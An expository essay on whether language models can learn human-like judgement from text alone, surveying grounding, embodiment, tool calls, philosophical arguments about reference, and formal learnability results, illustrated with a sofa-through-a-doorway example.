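# Learning human-like judgement from language alone, and what tool use adds

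## The question, and how language models are trained and given tools

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and many connect it to tools, which are outside programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, that it can call while it writes an answer. People ask these systems for facts and also for judgements, such as whether an email sounds rude or a plan is too risky. Human-like judgement here means assessing what is appropriate, plausible, fair, risky or relevant in a way that people recognise as reasonable.

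Researchers disagree about what a machine needs to judge like that. Some think human language and tools are enough. Others think something is still missing, but disagree about whether it is contact with the world through perception, a body that acts, or an explicit checker that decides what is right.

### The claim and its rivals

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that words do more than label categories that already exist in nature. Words also carry useful distinctions that generations of speakers worked out. Few people, if any, could invent number words, yet people learn them easily along with the rest of their language. A vocabulary holds thousands of these ready-made abstractions. On this account, a powerful enough learner that has to predict text well will recover them, along with the perceptual and causal relations that shaped what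 people wrote, and will end up with a compressed model of the world as people see it.

The strongest version of the claim is that human judgement is already in the text, because people have written down what they find rude, dangerous or silly, and often why. A good enough learner can extract it. The text it learns from cannot contain the result of a calculation nobody has done yet, this morning's prices, or confirmation that the answer just produced is correct, but tools can supply all of these as more text. On this view, eyes or a body would add nothing. Lupyan et al. make the much weaker claim that language is a key ingredient, and their argument does not depend on tools. They also grant that language models see orders of magnitude more language than any person does, so the strongest version depends heavily on what counts as "good enough".

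Someone might ask a language model, "Will this sofa fit through my door?" People have written a great deal about moving furniture, so a model trained only on text can explain that a sofa goes through end first, that its depth and height matter more than its length, that tilting helps and that the legs may unscrew. It can also ask for measurements. This is most of what a sensible friend would offer over the phone, but it doesn't settle whether this particular sofa will fit.

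Three rival requirements are in play.

- Grounding is a connection between words and what they are about that does not run only through other words. Its defenders hold that "door" has to connect to doors somewhere. A well-known thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable makes this case.
- Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, whose actions change what the system senses next. On this view good sense about sofas comes from pushing and lifting things.
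- External verification is a check by something other than the model, such as a test, a proof checker or a measurement. The worry behind it is that a fluent predictor cannot reliably sort its right answers from its wrong ones.

A system can have any one of these without the others. A camera fixed to a wall can link a model's words to a hallway, even if the model has no body and nothing checks its answers. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body that acts, but no words to ground. A proof assistant (software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules) verifies proofs without sensing anything. So an experiment showing that pictures help a model is not evidence that the model needs a body.

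Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that grounding does not require a body. They break intelligence into motivation, prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. They say prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, citing language models as proof. The other three need feedback from a consistent environment outside the symbols, but that environment can be digital. As an example of a task that needs no body, they imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline, with a cooperative human to move the funds and get past bot detection.

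Ma and Narayanan hold that a body brings grounding with it. The vacuum cleaner is a reason to doubt this if grounding is about words in particular. Ma and Narayanan also count tools and human feedback as sources of grounding. If they are right about that, a language model with tools is already grounded, and part of the larger dispute is about what to call it. They accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

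### How training works

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage brings in a different kind of information. The textbook account in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, begins with pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, into those tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really came next gets more probability. In symbols, training maximises

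$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters.

Suppose the text reads "the sofa was 90 cm deep and the doorway only 70 cm wide, so it didn't", and the next word is "fit". A model that gives "fit" a probability of 0.1 scores about −2.3 on that word (the natural logarithm of 0.1), and one that gives it 0.6 scores about −0.5. Improving from the first score to the second requires some understanding of widths, or at least of how people write about widths. Much of the dispute is about whether those two kinds of understanding are the same.

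A model that has only been pretrained gives poor advice. Given the sofa question, it may well continue with another question, as a page from a furniture forum would. Developers therefore finetune it on examples of instructions with good responses. Lupyan et al. note that this takes relatively little data and works only if the pretrained model is large enough, which suggests that the model had most of the competence before finetuning. According to van Duijn and colleagues, developers also train models to use tools at this stage.

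The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use another AI model for some of the comparisons, or train towards a written set of principles. The human comparisons give the language model a second source of human judgement, beyond what people happened to write in the pretraining text, because they directly record which of its own answers people prefer.

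For questions with a checkable answer, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program marks each attempt, typically +1 for correct and −1 for wrong. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same problem, and each mark is compared with the average. If two out of eight answers are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below, and training makes the right ones more likely. This works for mathematics and for code that must pass tests. It could also work for the geometry of a sofa, but there is no obvious way for a program to mark whether seven on a Sunday morning is a reasonable time to ask the neighbours to help carry it.

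Strictly, "language alone" means training on text only, without images, sound, robot data or program feedback. Pretraining on text and finetuning on written examples both meet this definition. Training with verifiable rewards does not, because the rewards come from running a program. Human ratings are a borderline case, because the answers are text but a rater's choice between them adds information that no document contained.

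### What happens in a tool call

In a tool call, a language model writes a request and an application carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The descriptions of those tools become part of the text the model reads, in a format familiar from its training. The model writes a structured request that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The application runs the tool, gets back 25 degrees, and sends the model everything so far plus that result. The model then continues from the longer text and writes that it is 25°C in Paris.

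Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application repeats this loop as long as the model's output ends in another request. According to Anthropic, the things a model cannot do from text alone include taking actions with side effects, such as sending an email, and getting fresh or external data.

Back to the sofa, now with a calculator. The user has given no measurements, so the model assumes some: an armless sofa 90 cm deep and 80 cm high, with a seat 40 cm off the floor at the front and a back 10 cm thick at the top, and a doorway of 78 cm. Pushed in end first, the sofa is too wide whether it stands on its feet or lies on its back. Tilting changes that. If the line from the front edge of the seat to the top of the back runs parallel to the side of the door frame, the width the sofa needs is

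$$\frac{90 \times 80 - 10 \times 40}{\sqrt{80^2 + 40^2}} \approx 76 \text{ cm}.$$

The model writes the expression into a request, the calculator returns 76, and the model's reply is that the sofa should just fit. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe anyone's actual sofa.

Now the user measures the sofa and the door frame. The sofa happens to match the guess, and the door frame is 80 cm wide. The answer is yes, with 4 cm to spare, and this time it is about the user's actual sofa and door. The facts came from the world, but they reached the model as words because the user took the measurements and reported them. Ma and Narayanan would count that exchange as grounding, though writers with a stricter definition would not.

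A camera then shows that the door, even when wide open, stands 5 cm into the opening, which the user never mentioned. That leaves 75 cm, so the sofa gets stuck unless somebody takes the door off its hinges. This may be a clear advantage of perception, but a better model trained only on text might have asked about the door, since advice on moving house often includes taking doors off. The camera mainly helps by revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

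OpenAI's guide allows a tool to return an image, but that helps only a model that has learned to process images. A text-only model would need another program to pick out the door and turn the picture into words or numbers. Van Duijn and colleagues make a related point about agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Running code that fails gives an agent feedback on its use of words such as "file" and "delete", but that feedback mostly arrives as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on the record. It is therefore useful to distinguish the model from the whole system of model, software and tools, because the system can give the right answer about the sofa without any change to the model.

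### Four things "enough" can mean

Much of the argument over whether language and tools suffice comes from people using "suffice" differently.

In the least demanding sense, a model has human-like judgement if it gives the answers people give. For example, if sensible people would say "measure the door first", the model only has to write the same. Surveys and benchmarks mostly test this.

Giving those answers for similar reasons requires more. A model that tracks width should change its answer when the doorway shrinks from 80 cm to 70 cm, but not when the question is only reworded. Answers on familiar cases can't show whether a model does this, because memorised text would produce the same answers. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore distinguish between evidence of how a model behaves, of what it encodes internally, and of whether it uses what it encodes. In one test they report, GPT-4 decoded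 a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects them.

Another question, that of reference, is whether the model's words are about the world at all. When it writes "your sofa", do those words refer to the object in the hallway, or do they only resemble the words of someone who could refer to it? Even if a model matched people's answers and reasoning, philosophers could still disagree about this.

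Acting well is different again, because it means getting the sofa into the living room without damaging the paintwork. A removal worker may do that every day without being able to explain the geometry. A model may have no way to lift anything, even if it can explain the geometry perfectly. Tools narrow this gap between explaining and acting much more for computer tasks than for physical ones like moving a sofa.

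### Why the leading models do not settle it

Today's best systems cannot settle whether human-like judgement can be learned from language alone, because their training was too mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists text, code, images, audio and video in the pretraining data, followed by instruction data, human preferences and reinforcement learning that can draw on theorem-proving data. The newer model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) still takes images, audio and video as input. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes training on web text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, then further training towards a written constitution. Paid workers also pick preferred answers, and the training included environments in which the model operates a computer. The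 model outputs only text, but that is not evidence that it learned only from text.

The term "large language model" adds to the confusion because, as Van Duijn and colleagues warn, it often covers systems that also process images and commands for tools. A language model said to have shown good judgement may therefore have been trained with every disputed factor except a physical body.

When a leading model succeeds at a task, we can't conclude that text was enough, since the images or the program feedback may have made the difference. When it fails, we also can't conclude that it needed perception, since it has already had a good deal of it, at least in the form of recorded pictures and sound. A success does show that a system without a body of its own can do the task, which matters for the dispute over embodiment.

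Testing what models can learn from language alone requires comparing models that differ in only one respect. Lupyan et al. propose doing this in reverse, by training networks only on nonlinguistic data and seeing whether they match language-trained ones on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They predict that such networks would do well at the kinds of intelligence animals have but struggle with analogy and with working out what other people think.

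## Philosophical arguments about meaning without contact with the world

Philosophers can set aside the mixed training of today's models by imagining a learner that has encountered only text and asking what it could know. Most of their arguments concern whether such a learner's words would mean anything. This is a question about reference, though people often mistake it for one about judgement.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

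Suppose someone who knows no Chinese has to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one character leads to more characters, and looking those up leads to still more. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to set out the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, and not one that is, in Harnad's words as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The argument goes:

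1. A system that handles only symbols can explain a symbol only with other symbols.
2. Someone who doesn't know what any of the symbols are about can't find out from explanations like that.
3. So the system's symbols mean something only to the people who read them.

Harnad's remedy was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, a perceiver forms sensory copies of objects and reduces the copies to the features that distinguish each category. Those features ground a basic set of words, and combining these words gives the rest of the language.

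*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the size of that basic set as a graph problem. In the graph, an arrow runs to each word from every word in its definition. Some of the arrows form loops, as when a dictionary defines "lid" as the cover of a box and "box" as a container with a lid. A reader who knows either word can work out the other, but has to know one of them already. A grounding set therefore needs at least one word from every loop. In a later essay, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad says the smallest such set may have as few as 1,000 content words, among those that children learn earliest.

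Although this leaves very little for the senses to do, Harnad doesn't think it helps a language model learn from text, because the model doesn't have even the first 1,000. On his account, a learner gets those by trying to do the right thing with each kind of thing and finding out when it was wrong, so a camera alone would not be enough. Like a dictionary, a model can still explain a new word to a person who already has the basic set, without its own words being about anything.

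The second premise is the weak point. A dictionary is a small sample of a language. A language model is also trained on recipes, quarrels and complaints to the council, and how people use a word there reveals a lot that its definition leaves out. Theorists have since tried to prove how much. The 1,000-word figure is also less relevant to judgement than it looks. Nobody can work out whether a one-line email to a colleague is rude from a definition of "rude" as "offensively impolite". A learner needs a great many cases to judge that, and text contains plenty of them.

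Harnad accepts that language models pass the verbal Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so that people can't tell it from a person. Harnad calls this cheating, because the models had a superhuman supply of crib notes written by people whose words were grounded. So the argument, if it works, shows that a model's words don't refer, but not whether the model gives the answers people would give.

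### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and replies to each person in place of the other. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the thought experiment to answer it.

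Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only form, and form alone does not reveal that relation, so neither the octopus nor a language model trained only on text learns meaning.

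Bender and Koller also predicted that if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer, because it has never perceived the things involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort. The octopus may simply have had too little language to learn from, since it overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text contains many descriptions of catapults.

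In their retelling, Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction and allow that the castaways may never notice the switch. The thought experiment still works, but it has much less to do with judgement, because if nobody could detect the switch from the answers, the missing meaning makes no difference to whether the advice is any good.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how meaning is defined. If meaning depends on what a speaker intends, a model could lack it even with cameras, because cameras don't supply intentions. The objection would then be more about minds than about contact with the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* grants that models plainly do not refer if reference requires human involvement with the world, but asks whether there are other ways to refer.

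### What a vocabulary already contains

Lupyan et al. start from what it takes to predict text and leave aside what any particular word is about. They conclude that a powerful enough learner ends up with a compressed model of the world as people see it. This conclusion needs two premises besides the distinctions a vocabulary already makes.

1. What people write depends on how things look, what causes what, and what other people think.
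2. A learner that has to predict very varied text does best if it models whatever produced the text.

Lupyan et al. cite studies in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, even though their other experience was the same. This supports the idea that words themselves contribute to learning. Some words also express judgement, unlike number words, which are Lupyan et al.'s main example. Calling a driver "reckless" both describes and condemns the driving, so a learner that can predict where people use "reckless" has learned a good deal about which risks people find unacceptable.

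The premise about prediction is the doubtful one. Lupyan et al. acknowledge that a model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" without learning much else. They think that predicting well across many subjects forces a model to learn more than such patterns, and it probably does. But training only rewards lower error, so where a shortcut nearly always works, there is little pressure to learn what lies behind it. This would produce failures like GPT-4's trouble with ciphers whose hidden sentence was improbable. The argument gives good reason to expect a language model to contain some model of the world, but it doesn't show which parts of that world model are accurate.

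Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that text works so well because it leaves out most of the detail and keeps the facts people care about. Half a minute of very poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes about 3. Text therefore leaves far fewer possible continuations to choose between, which Rothschild argues makes general reasoning computationally feasible. Rothschild also points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are ones trained extensively on language.

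That observation shows that language matters a great deal, and perhaps that current systems can't do without it. It is weaker evidence that language is enough, because many of the best systems also had images and program feedback. Still, Rothschild and Lupyan et al. come closer to the subject of judgement than Harnad or Bender and Koller do. If Rothschild and Lupyan et al. are right, a text-trained model could give the answers people give, for reasons that partly resemble people's own, even if the model's words don't refer to anything.

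*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises Piantadosi and Hill as claiming that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another. A model trained on text can learn many of those relations, so it can capture important aspects of meaning. For example, someone who can draw all the right conclusions from "the sofa is larger than the doorway" seems to understand the word "larger", whatever they have or haven't seen.

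The relations between words alone may fit more than one world. If every "left" in a language became "right" and vice versa, most of the relations between the words would stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this objection, arguing that countless networks of ideas are internally coherent and that something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.

A few fixed points might be enough to do that. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave language models a small text grid and showed them which direction words went with which positions. GPT-3, the largest model, extended the pattern to directions that weren't in the examples, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid. Given some examples, it also did well at supplying the numerical codes for new colour names. The colour result is less impressive, since web pages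 are full of colour codes and GPT-3 may have already met many of the answers. The rotated grids are harder to explain by memory, and they suggest that GPT-3 had already learned much of the structure from text and needed only a few examples to line it up, though the examples were themselves text.

In a 2024 paper that Lupyan et al. cite, David Chalmers challenges an assumption behind the demand for grounding, that nothing can think unless it can sense. He argues that there could be a "pure thinker" with no senses. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that it can't think. The idea is most convincing for mathematics and least convincing for questions like whether a soup is too salty. It removes an objection to language models, but it doesn't show that any of them thinks or judges well.

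### Referring to things one has never met

A student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, nobody would think they had made a false claim about Peano.

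This comparison comes from Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), which draws on a philosophical tradition called externalism. According to externalists, what a word refers to depends largely on its history and not on what the speaker knows. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" the word still refers to elms, because earlier speakers used it that way and experts can tell the trees apart. The paper's argument about language models has three steps.

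1. A speaker's word refers to something if the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the word traces back to that thing.
2. The text that a language model learns from has such a history.
3. So if the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer too, whatever it lacks in experience.

Mandelkern and Linzen support the idea that a language model could be a member of our speech community, though they do not claim to have settled the question. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. Izzy becomes a competent correspondent, and they think most people would accept him as a fellow speaker who can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably means something by messages such as "Get me out of here!" Those who doubt that language models mean anything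 will say that this is how he differs from a model.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes that objection. Its premises, as stated in another version of the paper, are that an expression has meaning on a given occasion only if certain intentions or attitudes lie behind it, and that language models have none of the right kind. The philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without reflecting on their speech community. They leave open whether a model could have such a minimal intention.

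Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think the argument covers too few words. It works best for names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". "Democracy" and "love" do not trace back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. Baggio and Murphy also argue that people, not words, refer, and that people need intentions and a model of the world to do so.

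Yet Baggio and Murphy acknowledge a problem with saying that a model's output means nothing. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, readers want to be able to call the sentence false. But if "Peano" in that sentence refers to nobody, the sentence can be false only under the meaning each reader gives it. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation, as opposed to the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community.

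In their best example, Baggio and Murphy return to the ants. Suppose somebody trained a model only on photographs of ant trails that had spelled out English sentences by accident, and it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing would follow about reference. An externalist can agree, since the ants' sentences have no history of use. But then two models could give identical answers even though only one of them refers to Peano. Both would give the same advice about whether an email is rude, so on this account, proving that a model's words refer does not show whether its judgement is any good.

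### When an internal state is about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states rather than its output. They separate five senses of "grounding". Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds and movements stored in the same system, and relational grounding connects it to other words. Communicative grounding is two speakers making sure they mean the same thing, and epistemic grounding is a link to a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, since the other kinds connect representations to more representations. Cojocariu (2026) agrees on that point in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

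Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding sensory data would not give a model more direct access to the world. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, and it would know more about the world than a language model, which matters for what it can do. But its access to the world would be no more direct, because it too would be predicting records that other beings had made.

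*The Vector Grounding Problem*, in its published version (2026), argues that a state inside a system is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired the state because carrying that information was useful. In a blog post on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how states in a model trained on text could meet both conditions. People who live in the world wrote the text, so it carries information about the world, as testimony carries information about quarks to people who have never handled one. Further training then favours states that help the model give accurate answers, and those states survive because of the information they carry.

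The second half of this is less secure than the first. In training from human feedback, raters reward answers they believe are accurate. If most raters believe a popular myth, training favours whatever helps the model repeat it, and the state may have been useful because it tracked raters' opinions rather than the facts. That is a problem for reference to the world, though it might be good enough for human-like judgement, where the model has to learn something close to what raters find reasonable.

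The argument also relies on more than language alone, at least in the strict sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that only predict text, and their best example is a board game. A network trained only to predict legal moves can develop internal states that record the position on the board, and those states affect which moves it predicts. But a board game has a small set of exact rules, and it is hard to say what would correspond to the board in a question about tact.

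Some readers find the account too generous. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they say that having states about the world doesn't require a mind or any understanding. But then meeting their two conditions is a modest achievement that falls some way short of good judgement. They also warn that a model's states might track features of the world that don't match human concepts at all. Such a model could refer successfully while reasoning in ways that people wouldn't recognise.

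### Living off other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People experience the world and write about it. Models learn from that writing, and people then interpret what the models produce. The models have access to the world only through human content, so their apparent competence depends on human experience.

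They make part of this precise. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. Let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

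which means that the model asserts nothing the ideal person couldn't have concluded. Anything beyond that is a hallucination. Since different people can type the same words in different situations, an answer that is safe for all of them has to stay within what is sound in every one of those situations.

That last condition captures something about good judgement. Someone who asks "Is it too late to ring her?" might have a friend who works nights or a friend with a new baby. A careful reply is either an answer that holds in both cases or a question about the friend. The definition of soundness is odd, however, because an answer can be sound but false if the reliable sources were wrong, and true but still a hallucination if nothing available supported it. The formal test therefore measures agreement with what people could justifiably say. The claim about getting round the grounding problem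 is a separate claim about reference.

Harnad welcomes the conclusion but thinks the framework oversimplifies experience by representing it as a single arrow from people to the world. For Harnad, what matters is being able to do things with the objects that words refer to. Harnad also disagrees that people and models are in the same position. People learn about quarks from books too, but they do it using words grounded in their own experience.

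It isn't clear how much this dependence should count against a model's judgement, since a person who learned good manners entirely by watching an aunt still has good manners. Dependence matters more when the source doesn't cover something, because the learner can't check the world directly. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this limit by comparing a language to a shared codebook in which each word is an index. Text contains the indices and the relations between them, but the content that an index points to is in the reader's head. A text-only model has to infer that content from neighbouring entries, somewhat as a person born blind learns what animals look like.

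People differ in what they mean by common words more than they realise. In one study that Xie and Alanwar cite, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, and each person assumed that the others shared theirs. If people can converse despite these differences, a model may not need the exact meanings either to judge as people do. It would be at a disadvantage mainly where the answer depends on a detail that nobody put into words.

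Ma and Narayanan, who hold that intelligence needs grounding, have a different reason for thinking that prediction from text falls short. They argue that a system that only predicts treats every symbol as just another member of a set and has no way to rank some states of the world as better than others. To have goals, they say, it needs values that come from outside the symbols. This seems right about goals but is less convincing about judgement, because people constantly write down what they think is better and worse, and a model can learn that ranking even if it has no goals of its own. Ma and Narayanan allow that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but they don't think intelligence requires physical intuition, though some everyday requests, such as help moving a sofa, may call for it.

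### Whether a tool result grounds a word

The weather tool described earlier returned 25 degrees for Paris. One could say that this connects the model's word "warm" to the world through a thermometer. John Searle rejected a similar idea in his Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reports Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones to the room would not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese". This objection applies even more clearly to tool results, which usually arrive as text. But it may also rule out meaning in people, since nerves deliver only electrical pulses to the brain, and nobody concludes from this that people's words are about nothing.

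Ma and Narayanan are the most favourable to tools, which they count as a source of grounding. Floridi and colleagues recommend tools and verification to increase the number of situations in which a model's answers are sound, but warn against attributing understanding to the model. For Mandelkern and Linzen, a tool result should change little, because the word "Paris" already refers to Paris through its history. A tool might help with the words that Baggio and Murphy raised, however. If an application reports the user's location, "here" in the model's answer at least has a place to refer to. For Piantadosi and Hill, a tool result would be one more input, and its meaning would depend on how the model's states respond to it.

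Bender and Koller would presumably count the number 25, returned by a weather service, as more linguistic form. They say a learner needs "a means of hypothesizing and testing the underlying communicative intents", and a weather service has no intentions to test. Asking the user "do you mean warm enough to swim?" comes closer to meeting that need than any thermometer reading does, and it requires no tool.

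For Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether a tool connects a model's words to the world depends on the tool and on how the model was trained. Looking something up in a database only moves the question to how the database entries got their meaning. A live thermometer reading from Paris is better, because it varies with the temperature there. But the model's states must also have been selected for using such information successfully. This is plausible if developers trained the model with tools and rewarded correct answers, and less plausible if they connected the thermometer only after training. Similarly, they say that attaching a language model to a robot body doesn't give it new powers of reference merely because another part of the system moves around. They leave open whether what refers in a system with tools is the model, a planning component, or the whole loop of requests and results over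 time.

Using the weather tool clearly doesn't meet Harnad's requirement for bodily skill, since the model never does anything with warm or cold things. Files are a harder case. A model that works on a computer can create a file, rename it, or delete the wrong file and get an error message when it next tries to open that file. This is trial and error, with corrective feedback, on the things the word "file" refers to. Harnad would still say no, because the model has no senses or limbs. But people don't touch files either, and if a person's understanding of "file" depends on what they can do with files, it is hard to see why the model's couldn't.

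## Formal results on what text can reveal

Theorists have to simplify heavily to prove anything about how much text can reveal. They idealise the learner, and most of their theorems concern something narrower than judgement, such as whether two expressions have the same value or what a speaker meant by one sentence.

### Learning which expressions are equal

Bender and Koller, who proposed the octopus thought experiment, also argued that nobody could learn what computer programs do only from reading code. One reply is that code often contains tests. A programmer who has written `x = 3` may add `assert x == 3`, a line that stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so a reader who saw enough of them could begin to work out what the rest of the code does.

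Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this reply into a mathematical question. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets the right answer. Real text is less generous, because it contains only the assertions that somebody happened to write. The learner has to give each expression a representation that preserves these equalities. In symbols,

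$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa) = 1$$

where $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ is the value of the expression $e$ in the context $\kappa$, $\mu(e)$ is the learner's representation of $e$, and $\delta$ is a program that compares two representations and outputs 1 if it judges them equal. The comparing program can't ask any questions of its own. If one learner can do this for every language in some class, it "emulates" the meaning of those languages.

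The first theorem covers languages in which every expression has the same value wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can always emulate these, and the proof is a search procedure:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Go down the list, asking whether each string is equal to the expression.
3. Stop at the first "yes" and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

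In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, the learner takes "2+6" and asks whether it equals "0", "1", "2" and so on, getting its first "yes" at "8". The search for "5+3" also stops at "8", so the two expressions get the same representation, while "4+5" stops at "9" and gets a different one. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. Since an expression's value never changes with context, the result of each comparison holds in every context.

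The learner never finds out that "8" can be a number of cats or chairs. It learns only which expressions are equivalent, which is all that emulation requires. Merrill and colleagues show that the same approach works for other relations between expressions, such as one implying another, but each representation is then a table whose size grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

### A hidden number

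The second theorem concerns languages in which values do depend on context. Consider this short Python program:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has a number, such as 5 or 300, in place of `n`. `M` is the same in every program of the language, but the learner doesn't know its value, which could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

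Suppose `M` is infinite. The learner queries `n` = 5, then 300, then 1,000, and each time the answer is that `leq()` equals `True`. It must eventually stop querying and settle on its representations. Say it stops after 1,000. If `M` had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and settled on the same representations. But for `n` = 1,001, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of these two languages. More queries don't help, because `M` could always be one more than the largest number queried.

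Much of this limit on learning from text comes from letting `n` grow without limit. Think of `n` as the width of a sofa and `M` as the width of a doorway. If sofas come in whole centimetres and are never wider than two metres, the learner can start by asking whether a 100 cm sofa fits, then halve the remaining range each time, and needs at most eight questions. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that if `n` has a maximum, binary search finds `M` or establishes that it is above the maximum, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of that maximum.

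The theorem applies to any learner that has to settle an unbounded question from a finite number of observations, not just one that learns from text. Someone who pushed wider and wider boxes through the doorway would also get only finitely many answers, and no tape measure could establish that a doorway is infinitely wide. The theorem also counts a single wrong answer as failure, so a learner that is right about every sofa anyone will ever build still fails if it is wrong about one a mile wide. Ordinary text has an advantage over the programs in the proof, because people write things like "the doorway is 80 cm wide", while none of the programs ever states the value of `M`.

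Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover natural languages, but they expect English to be, if anything, harder to learn than code. They sketch an English version in which a text begins "There is a number" and continues with the claim that some particular number is less than it.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested how context affects what real networks learn about meaning. They invented a language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", in which a formula has the same value wherever it appears. They trained a small network of the same design as GPT-2 on 819 million statements that one formula equals another. A simple classifier then predicted, from the network's internal states, whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared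 with 50% for guessing. In another version of the language, a "not" could change the value of a "true" or "false" elsewhere in the formula, and accuracy fell to 79.9%.

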